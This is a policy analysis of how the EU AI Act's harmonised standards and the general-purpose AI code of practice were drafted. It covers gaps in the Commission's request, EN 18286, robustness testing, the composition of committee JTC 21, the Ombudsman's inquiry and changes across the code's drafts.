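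Most of the gaps in the last column come from the Act rather than the standards committee. The Commission requested standards only for particular articles, so the request left out any commitment that legislators had not written into those articles. Article 13, for example, covers information for deployers, so a standard that supports it may help a bank understand its credit-scoring system but won't help an applicant understand a refusal. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is in Article 50, which the request doesn't cover. The Commission has relied on a voluntary code of practice for the Act's transparency rules instead.

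### Energy and resource use

The legislators did want standards on energy use. Under Article 40(2) of the 2024 text, the Commission's request must also cover reporting and documentation that would improve the resource performance of AI systems, for instance by reducing the energy that a high-risk system consumes over its life. None of the ten areas in the June 2025 request covers this. The Commission cites Article 40(2) twice in the preamble, on the need for clear and consistent standards and on evidence of the standards bodies' best efforts, but doesn't mention energy either time. The request lists environmental protection only among the general public interests that the standards should help to protect, and attaches no technical requirement to it.

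The gap most likely arose because the Commission drew up its 2023 request before the Act had its final text. In the same preamble, the Commission writes that the scope should stay as it was in that request. It doesn't explain why it left the gap open in a revision meant to reflect the final text. The Commission could still issue a separate request.

JTC 21 has done some of this work without a request from the Commission. It has published a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and is writing prEN 18287, on how to evaluate a system's environmental impact. But a standard legally counts as harmonised only if the Commission requested it, so following prEN 18287 gives a provider no presumption of conformity, and a provider can ignore it without breaking any rule. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported in November that new projects with no direct link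 to the Commission's request were on hold, although prEN 18287 was still on the Luxembourg list the following July.

ALTAI's questions on energy and carbon came with the words "where possible". In the request, the commitment has shrunk further, to a general aim.

### How the Commission judges a draft

In a reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman, the European Commission explained that its officials judge drafts by a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be consistent with EU law and must not reinterpret it. The checklist also covers four points that affect which commitments can get into a standard at all:

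- The wording must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests must be reproducible.
- Their results must let someone verify compliance objectively.
- Requirements must concern the design and properties of the product, not the company behind it or that company's competence or resources.

A standard for human oversight could require the system to stop within two seconds of an overseer pressing a button. This is a property of the product, so any laboratory can test it and get the same answer. The standard could also require the overseer to understand the system well enough to disagree with it. This probably matters more, but it depends on the person and on the deployer's training budget, so two laboratories with different volunteers could get different results. Drafters who want the Commission's approval therefore have good reason to write the first requirement and leave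 out the second, or to replace the second with something they can count, such as the number of warnings on the screen.

The criteria are still sensible, because a law with fines attached needs tests on which a provider and an inspector will agree. The four assessors of the Norwegian recommender produced four different ALTAI charts, and nobody could say which was right. Legal requirements that a standard leaves out remain in the Act. Each standard must have an annex that shows which legal requirements it covers and which it doesn't, and the presumption of conformity extends only to those it covers. In principle, anyone looking for what a standard drops from the law can start with that annex.

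AI systems, however, are hard to test reproducibly. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. A laboratory can prevent this by fixing the software versions, the hardware and the model's random choices, but it is then no longer testing the system under the conditions in which people use it. Bisconti and Galisai suggest redefining reproducibility so that two laboratories need measurements within an agreed range rather than identical outputs. Each laboratory would also report how much its results varied between runs.

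That works for an error rate. Bisconti and Galisai are less hopeful about bias and the potential for manipulation, which depend on context and need a set of realistic scenarios rather than a single score. Such scenarios are hard to describe precisely enough for independent laboratories to reach similar results. The criteria therefore favour accuracy over fairness, even though the HLEG ranked both equally.

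The Commission can't have applied the fourth criterion literally in every case. Article 17 regulates the provider's organisation, and the October 2025 draft of its supporting standard, EN 18286, has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission later cited the finished standard. The request also allows specifications based on processes. The criterion evidently isn't applied strictly where the law regulates an organisation. It is unclear what that means for human oversight, where the law regulates a product that only works with competent people.

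### The review of February 2025

The Commission tried out the checklist in February 2025, about two months before the standards were originally due. Around a dozen officials, some from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

These are serious faults so close to a deadline. If two drafts each leave a duty to the other, a provider could follow both and still miss it. But the Commission's account, only a few lines long, doesn't name the drafts or give examples, and "level of detail" could mean that a draft was too vague, too specific or uneven. Outsiders can't check which commitments the drafters then changed, because the working documents are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency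 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) deals with this practice.

The review did lead to closer supervision. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), by December 2025 the Commission planned to assess every requested standard before the public saw it. This should catch faults earlier, but some changes will be made before there is a public draft to compare with the final text.

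### ISO/IEC 42001 and the meaning of risk

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, but the Commission found it unsuitable for the quality management requirements in Article 17. The Commission said that the standard and the Act understand risk differently and that their management systems have different overall objectives. JTC 21 might otherwise have adopted the standard, since European standards bodies often adopt international standards whole and the Commission's request allows this where a standard is compatible with the Act.

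ISO's management-system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and an organisation usually considers that effect on its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The Commission's explanation doesn't discuss the two definitions.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A new version is much faster, but it wrongly rejects more people with career gaps. If the company defines risk as risk to its own objectives, it can weigh the extra sales from a faster product against the chance of complaints and decide to release it. Under the Act's definition of risk, the extra sales don't count. The company has to consider how many applicants the software will wrongly reject and how badly that will affect them, even if none of them would ever find out and complain.

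ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of what AI systems could do to individuals and to society, so a conscientious company might well notice the rejected applicants. The difference in objectives is harder to overcome, because an organisation using the standard sets its own objectives for AI and manages itself towards them, whereas Article 17 requires a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act.

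### What EN 18286 does instead

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page for EN 18286 reproduces much of the October 2025 draft, though the final wording may differ. In the draft, "quality" means that a system meets the regulatory requirements that apply to it. The draft notes that this departs from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, in which customers' expectations also count. An employer might be satisfied with software that filters out job applicants over 50, but the software would not have quality in this sense.

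The draft also adopts the Act's concept of risk and counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, alongside injury and damage to property or the environment. A provider judges the severity of a risk to rights by considering the nature and scale of the harm, whether it can be remedied, and whether it affects children or other especially vulnerable people. The drafters state that severity doesn't have to be a number, so providers don't have to add up rights as in the bank's flawed scoring exercise.

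This is a considerable gain over ALTAI, which recommended a fundamental rights assessment that organisations could skip. Here fundamental rights are part of the definitions on which the provider's whole risk process depends, and that process continues for as long as the system is in use.

The draft is weaker on consultation, which it leaves optional for providers, as Article 27 does for deployers. Its annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights is "informative", which means that it offers guidance and contains no requirements. According to a note elsewhere in the draft, checking the controls on risks to these rights "can include" consultation with people who may be affected, or with civil society groups on their behalf. In standards, as Bisconti and Galisai explain, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" only a possibility.

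The draft also has a clause on environmental sustainability, one of the few places where the HLEG's sixth requirement remains. However, a clause in a quality management standard is a poor substitute for a standard on energy use.

EN 18286 took about a year to get from public draft to legal effect:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Draft ready for public enquiry, in which anyone can comment |
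| January 2026 | Enquiry ends |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote of the national standards bodies closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes legal effect after the Official Journal cites it |

The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such decisions, and the date the enquiry ended comes from Nannini and colleagues. EN 18286 went through a formal vote, a step that six of the most delayed drafts may skip. CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything".

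### What a certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor examined how an organisation, or the part of it that the certificate covers, manages AI and found that it met the standard. This has some value to a buyer because a certified supplier should be able to say who is responsible for a system and produce records about it. The Norwegian company could not get that much information about its recommender.

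An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that any particular system is accurate, secure or fair. It gives no presumption of conformity with any part of the AI Act, including Article 17. A supplier that advertises it as proof of compliance is mistaken, though much of the work behind it will be reusable. The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and providers may fit the draft's requirements into a quality system they already have.

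EN 18286 is a management-system standard, and it gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. A provider that follows it can presume that its procedures satisfy Article 17, but not that its software satisfies the requirements on accuracy or human oversight.

The standard also depends on others that don't exist yet. For each of those requirements, the draft lets the provider choose among harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, "common specifications" (technical rules that the Commission itself issues), other standards, and its own technical solutions. The Official Journal has cited no harmonised standard for these requirements, and the Commission told the ombudsman that it had no plans at that stage for common specifications. Providers are left with other standards or their own solutions. The drafters give the example of a maker of fall detectors that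 uses a method it developed in-house after a thorough risk assessment. A careful company may do this well, but a careless one can set up all the right procedures for selecting a test and still choose one it will pass.

### Robustness without a test

The HLEG wanted systems to be secure, accurate and reliable. Article 15 made this a legal duty by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The duty is no more precise than the HLEG's principle. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lost in Vagueness* that the article contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds.

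The technical literature has not settled what robustness means either. European bodies have adopted an international report on neural networks that describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no product can do. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the word has no definite meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must remain stable and what kind of disturbance the system must withstand. The aspect that matters differs between products. A filter that selects videos for children should lose some harmless ones rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop may accept false alarms from its camera system if it catches more thieves. The kind of disturbance depends on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

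Two published systems look very similar, since both use neural networks to find disease in medical images. The first detects kidney cancer in tissue samples. Its researchers tested it against six methods of deliberately altering the images to make the system misread them, each at three strengths. The second looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States, to see whether it still worked on a different population. Both teams measured how much the system's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones declined, but the tests otherwise had little in common, so a system could resist all six attacks and still fail on patients from another country.

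A provider that can choose its own test may choose a flattering one. Imagine an X-ray system whose score is the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one:

| Test | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images from the home hospital | 0.95 | |
| The same images with slight blurring | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Images from a hospital abroad | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A provider that reports only the blurring test meets three of the Commission's four criteria: the test is reproducible, the result is objectively verifiable, and the requirement concerns the product. Yet the result is of no use to a foreign hospital. Only the first criterion, that the wording leave no room for arbitrary choices, would prevent this, because the standard would have to specify which test to run.

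In its request, the Commission expects providers to choose the accuracy metric and level themselves, declare both, and measure and validate them reliably. The standards should set metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified". Buyers can check a declared figure and inspectors can enforce it, but, as with New York's ratio, it does not have to reach any minimum.

Bisconti and Galisai give a good reason for not setting a threshold in a general standard: a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the methods and the evidence, and that further standards for each sector set the thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues want a similar arrangement, plus a repository of recommended tests that the standards bodies would maintain and providers could add to. The JRC's advice, by contrast, preferred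 a small number of general standards, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, but wanted them to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible. The Commission's request allows for sector standards and requires at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them where possible.

Sector standards would be better if there were time to write them, but a committee that is late with ten general areas is unlikely to produce separate thresholds for hospitals, banks and schools soon. The repository would be quicker, but its contents would only be informative, and providers would presumably propose tests that suit their own products. A modest alternative would be to require providers to report results on people who differ from those in the training data, without setting a threshold. This would reveal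 the loss of 0.15 in the example and let the foreign hospital decide whether to accept it. Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025, when the robustness draft was still confidential, so the draft may since have become more specific than they expected.

### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the standards in April 2025. That month, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that they expected to finish in 2026. In June the Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which they also missed. In October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target.

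The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the first group, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for the second, 12 months later.

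The legislators explain this change in the preamble to the amendment, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They state that the delay in preparing standards made compliance a heavier burden than expected. They also cite the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements, and don't indicate which cause weighed more. They may have had other reasons they were unwilling to give, but the preamble is direct evidence that the missing standards played a part.

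It is more doubtful whether they made the postponement necessary. Nothing in Articles 9 to 15 depends on a standard. EN 18286's own drafters write that the legal requirements support conformity assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". The Commission could also have prepared common specifications as a stopgap, but it preferred to wait for the standards bodies and consider guidance in the meantime.

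The main argument for waiting is cost. Bisconti and Galisai explain that without standards, every provider has to invent its own proof that a system is good enough, and every assessor has to evaluate that proof from scratch. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, but a firm with ten employees may give up on the product. These proofs would also have varied in quality, and some would have proved as little as the blurring test.

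The delay harms the people AI systems make decisions about. If a hiring system wrongly rejects someone in early 2027, the Act's requirements on human oversight, data quality and accuracy will not yet apply, although all of them have been law since 2024. Legislators can therefore suspend a commitment without weakening its wording.

The new dates don't depend on the standards either, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to citation in the Official Journal. The draft on human oversight was out for comment in August 2026. At the same pace, it would be cited in August 2027, and providers would have about four months to apply it before the duties start. The 2025 text of the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will also have to act before that date to keep the request in force.

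## The AI Act's technical standards: who writes them

Some of the people who write the AI Act's standards work for companies that will have to follow them. The Commission defends this because it thinks the standards need industry's technical knowledge. Critics say that companies dominate JTC 21, the committee responsible. Their claim is hard to check because nobody publishes a list of the committee's members and their employers.

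### How a draft becomes a standard

CEN and CENELEC, which set up JTC 21 in June 2021, are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The Commission did not give the work to ETSI, the third European standards body. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the corporate lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, this was because US and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

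Experts in five working groups write the drafts. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it and set the terms of the discussion. The experts then look for consensus, which doesn't require everyone to agree. Even so, the Joint Research Centre found that disagreements over which standards to write and what each should cover had caused delays.

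| Step | Who can speak | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting in a working group | Registered experts, including those from consumer groups and unions; Commission officials as observers | The experts, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body | National standards bodies vote on the draft |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | National standards bodies |
| Citation in the Official Journal | The Commission's reviewers | The Commission |
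| Objection after citation | Member states and the European Parliament | The Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation |

Far more people can discuss a draft standard than can vote on it. A trade union's expert may argue for a clause for two years, but only the national bodies vote on the finished text. Commission officials have no vote either. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of them were registered as observers, who explain the law to the experts and warn them of problems but don't write the standards. Their warnings still matter because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard.

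### The cost of taking part

Most experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, says they usually pay the national body's membership fee and then ask to join its delegation. A company with branches in several EU countries can do this in each of them.

That gives large companies an advantage at the drafting stage. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands together and made very similar points, and that they turned out to have the same line manager. Dornier had also seen an expert defend a comment from a colleague who was representing another country. Someone who didn't know where these people worked could have mistaken their agreement for a consensus across Europe.

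Consultants make this harder to detect because they don't have to declare who is paying them. Some of the group's unnamed sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where those companies have no office, but the report doesn't identify a client.

The Commission replies that anyone interested can register with their national body. But a consumer group with two employees has to pay the fee and send somebody to meetings for several years. In its own evaluation of the standards system, which covers much more than AI, the Commission found that the length of the process and the cost of attending were among the main difficulties for such groups.

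### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, for people who said they were involved in JTC 21, and found 143. Of these, 55% represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. The American firms tended to send more people each. Microsoft and IBM, for example, each had four current employees involved. Euronews (2025) reported at least three members from Google, but two of them had recently left the company.

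When the group put its figures to the European Commission, officials did not dispute the general picture. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although the Commission had no official statistics. It also said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the group had found at most about 70% of them.

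Thirteen months later, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a very different account, saying that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched on 14 March 2025.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Inclusiveness task group |
|---|---|---|
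| When | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| Method | Online search for people who say they take part | Questionnaire on nationality, gender and interests represented |
| People counted | 143 of more than 200 | Not stated by the Commission |
| Response rate | None, as nobody had to respond | Not stated by the Commission |
| Where consultants count | With companies, in the 55% | Unclear, because the Commission doesn't define "independents" |
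| Result | Companies and consultancies are the majority | Everyone else is the majority |
| Where to find the results | A public report | A platform for CEN and CENELEC's experts |

The committee is unlikely to have changed that much in ten weeks. A simpler explanation is that the two counts classify the consultants differently. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 29 of the 143 people fall outside the four groups. If none of these 29 works for a company, then 65 people (45%) are outside industry when the 24 consultants are counted as industry, and 89 (62%) are when the consultants are counted as independents, which is enough to change which side has the majority.

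Each method may also have overrepresented one group. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their work on a standards committee, so an online search will find them easily. People who worry about diversity may be the most likely to answer a questionnaire about it, and a trade union confederation leads the task group that sent this one out. Without a response rate, nobody can tell how much this skewed the results.

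Corporate Europe Observatory's figures deserve somewhat more trust, because readers can see its categories and the Commission initially accepted its conclusion. But companies alone make up only 38% of the people it found, which is not a majority. The Commission's later figure can't count against the earlier one until the Commission defines "independents".

Neither count measures influence. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told the group that large companies typically have more resources than non-profit organisations, even when the non-profits "mobilise everything they can". He also said that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. As chair, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so his account is better evidence than the anonymous accounts.

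The Commission considers a strong industry presence reasonable. Companies are the main users of the standards, and someone who has never built an AI system may write a test that no laboratory can run. The Commission adds that JTC 21 has many more experts in law and fundamental rights, and many more representatives of consumers and workers, than other work on product safety. That may well be true, but the comparison shows little, because earlier product safety standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy is flammable, which call for fewer experts on discrimination.

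### Consumers, workers and the environment

EU law gives a special role to four organisations that represent small businesses and the public in standards work. The EU pays them grants, and the Commission consults them before it requests a standard. These are the average annual sums for all their standards work, not just AI:

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU grants per year | Part in JTC 21 |
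|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

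Leading a working group brings influence. The group that SBS leads wrote EN 18286, the only standard cited so far. But SBS represents firms, many of which will have to comply with the standards, so its position doesn't show that the public has much say. Other organizations take an active part without leading a working group, including 5Rights (which works on children's rights), Equinet (a network of equality bodies) and Algorithm Audit.

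The Commission describes ECOS as "less active" and says it seems to monitor the drafts without joining the technical discussions. This is the Commission's impression, and ECOS's own account is missing. The standards contain almost no environmental requirements, which fits that impression, but ECOS's inactivity probably isn't the cause. The Commission had left energy use out of its request for the standards, so an environmental group with limited money had little reason to send engineers to meetings about logging and data quality.

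Besides attending meetings, ANEC presented its own checklist in October 2025 for judging whether a draft AI standard protects consumers and fundamental rights, and tried it on a case from financial services. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) publicised the checklist. The newsletter is one of the few public sources on the committee's work and had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

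Some critics doubt that better representation would be enough. In *Inclusive AI governance*, an Ada Lovelace Institute paper, Galvagna (2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC proposes a legal limit that would stop EU laws from relying on standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. On this view, even a committee with perfectly balanced membership should not decide how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system. The objection is serious, but somebody has to turn the Act's requirement into a test, and if neither legislators nor a committee does it, each provider will do it alone.

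An article in The European Files presents the standards bodies' side. It describes the process as rigorous, based on consensus and open to academia, industry, small firms and representatives of society, who all "have a voice". That description is fair as far as the right to speak is concerned.

### What outsiders cannot see

The members' platform lists experts' names, contact details and the national body that appointed them, but not their employers. In meetings, participants hear only a person's name and country, according to *Bias baked in*, so even members may not know who a colleague works for.

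CEN and CENELEC also keep minutes, agendas and working documents from the public. Their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a commitment not to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation, but the full sentence covers only information that isn't in the official minutes, and allows disclosure with prior consent. Participants still seem to read it broadly. One source from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee."

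In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that wrote EN 18286. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a review but didn't. The answer about minutes was a little evasive, since the Commission had explained in January that CEN and CENELEC upload the minutes to the platform after each meeting. It later told the Ombudsman that five officials in the AI Office's compliance unit had access to JTC 21's folders there.

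The Commission has given several reasons for the secrecy, and they don't all justify the same amount of it.

The main reasons for withholding drafts and minutes are copyright and commercial interest. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and a company that could download a nearly finished draft might not buy the final version. This makes some sense for drafts, but it is a weak reason to withhold a list of employers, because such a list is no substitute for a standard.

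Data protection is a better reason to withhold the list, since it contains names and contact details. But CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each company without naming anyone, once they had collected the information.

The Commission also argues that drafts and minutes fall outside a March 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In that case, brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission argues that a standard has this status only after the Official Journal has cited it. By the same reasoning, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since its citation in October 2026. Members of the public now have a strong claim to see the final text, but no similar claim to find out how the experts arrived at it.

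Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every company that makes AI systems. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against disclosing them, since an engineer from a software company could still take part after publicly disclosing her employer.

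### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It asked for publication of the experts' affiliations, disclosure of consultants' clients, public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests. Because the Ombudsman investigates the EU's institutions, her inquiry (case 1974/2025/MIK) was about how the Commission supervises CEN and CENELEC.

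European Ombudsman Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions. In its January response, the Commission had denied responsibility for the content of standards or "the way in which" the standards bodies "produce it". In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law. In James Elliott Construction, a 2016 ruling about building materials, the Court of Justice had relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

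In its answer of 12 February 2026, the Commission conceded that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts. It pointed out that CEN and CENELEC have to report on the request every six months, including on who takes part. It still maintained that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU law.

In April Anjinho wrote again, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important transparency issues remained. The Court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

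She closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three findings in the Commission's favour:

- It had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable throughout the process.
- The standards go through a "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them.
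- It is working to increase the participation of civil society.

Anjinho also stressed that transparency matters when designing any measure that will play a key role in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made "a series of suggestions", which the summary doesn't list. The European Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later under a headline about greater transparency, with no mention of maladministration.

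The decision clears the Commission of administrative failings. It doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21, and the summary contains no count of members. It also doesn't give Corporate Europe Observatory the publication it had asked for, because the Ombudsman encouraged openness but didn't find that the law required it.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 standardisation regulation, which governs its dealings with CEN and CENELEC. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the new regulation should speed up the production of standards and increase the representation of smaller companies. OpenForum Europe, an organisation concerned with openness in computing, welcomed the proposal (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Parliament and the Council could go further and use it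 to require the publication of experts' employers.

### The shortcut of October 2025

After the standards missed their second deadline, CEN and CENELEC's technical board changed the procedure at its meeting of 14 to 16 October 2025. It allowed a draft to go straight to publication without a formal vote if the national bodies had voted for it in the public enquiry. It also asked JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments.

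Suppose a national body votes in the enquiry for a draft on bias but asks for a stricter test. If the drafters ignore the request, the body can normally vote against the final text, but under the shortcut it has already cast its only vote.

ETUC doesn't say whether drafters must address the enquiry's comments before publication or may leave them for a later edition. The board seems to expect the working groups to address them eventually, because its pause on new projects lasts until they do.

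The small groups may limit consumer organisations' influence more than the lack of a vote does. An expert from a consumer organisation who can attend one meeting a month is less likely to count as "already active" than an engineer whose employer pays her to work on standards full time. But ANEC's experts are active in every working group, so some may have been chosen.

According to the newsletter, "some experts" in the working groups had concerns about the decisions, but it doesn't name them or explain their concerns. The committee's chair drew up a plan for applying the measures that was meant to take the concerns into account. There was a strong case for hurrying, since the Act's duties were then less than a year away. EN 18286 still had a formal vote, so the shortcut did not affect the only standard now in force.

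### Tracing a change to its cause

Because minutes and working drafts are not public, outsiders can often tell when these standards changed but not why. The November 2025 newsletter, for example, prints a new scope for prEN 18229-1, which then covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The new text is "primarily intended for" organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The newsletter doesn't include the old scope or name anyone who asked for the change, so a reader can't tell whether the old version offered more to deployers. Human oversight moved to a separate draft during 2026, again without a public explanation linking the move to a particular request.

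The origin of EN 18286's concept of risk is easier to trace. By 8 January 2025, the Commission had objected in writing to the concept in ISO/IEC 42001. Its officials were attending the working groups' meetings, so the drafters will have known its view. On 14 October 2025, the working group unanimously agreed on the draft, which used the Act's concept instead.

The objection came before the draft and very probably reached the drafters, and the Commission could have refused to cite a standard that ignored it. No public minute shows that the drafters chose the wording because of the objection, and they could have taken the concept directly from the Act. Still, the evidence for the Commission's influence here is much stronger than the evidence for any company's. The result also differs from what Hallensleben said global companies wanted, because on this point the European standard moved away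 from the international one.

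## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: what changed across the drafts

JTC 21 keeps its working drafts confidential, but anyone can compare the three drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with the final text. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The AI Act sets duties for the developers of these models that are separate from those for high-risk systems.

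The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also do so by other means. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", a phrase the Institute quotes, so it gives a company less protection than the presumption of conformity would.

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the code into two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model documents it and adopts a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models that could do harm on a large scale, also take on safety and security commitments. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

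Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the code. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they had no financial interests in the matter. They received 427 submissions before they started and 354 on the first draft. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part in the working groups. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, who needed technical facts that only the developers had, but these workshops gave companies an extra chance to argue their case.

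### The four texts

| Commitment | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that companies must always assess | Six, including "large-scale discrimination" | Discrimination still on the list | Four; discrimination is among the "other types of risks for potential consideration" | The same four, plus a duty to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
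| Outside evaluators | "Independent expert systemic risk and mitigation assessments" | "External risk assessment" | Required before release, with exceptions and a grace period | Required before release, with exceptions |
| Performance indicators | Planned, with "a multitude" for severe risks | Examples, described as "preliminary" | Removed | None |
| Publication of safety documents | A measure on "Public transparency" | A commitment on "Public transparency" | Only where necessary for dealing with risks | Summaries, only where necessary for dealing with risks |
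| Energy reporting | Developers document energy consumption | Kept | Part of a standard form | Part of the form, but a company may leave out the training figure if a supplier withholds key data |

The first draft had 22 numbered measures and the final text has 12 commitments. The chairs cut less of the code than these counts suggest, because they moved some duties under other headings. For example, outside evaluation no longer has its own commitment, but the duty is in an appendix.

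### Discrimination and other fundamental rights risks

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists the original six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft kept cyberattacks, the weapons risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control is more prominent in the code than it was in 2019, when the HLEG reduced its long-term risks to a footnote.

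The disagreement over discrimination was mainly about the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models but also mentions harm to fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticises the chairs for limiting the code's list to risks that arise strictly from those capabilities.

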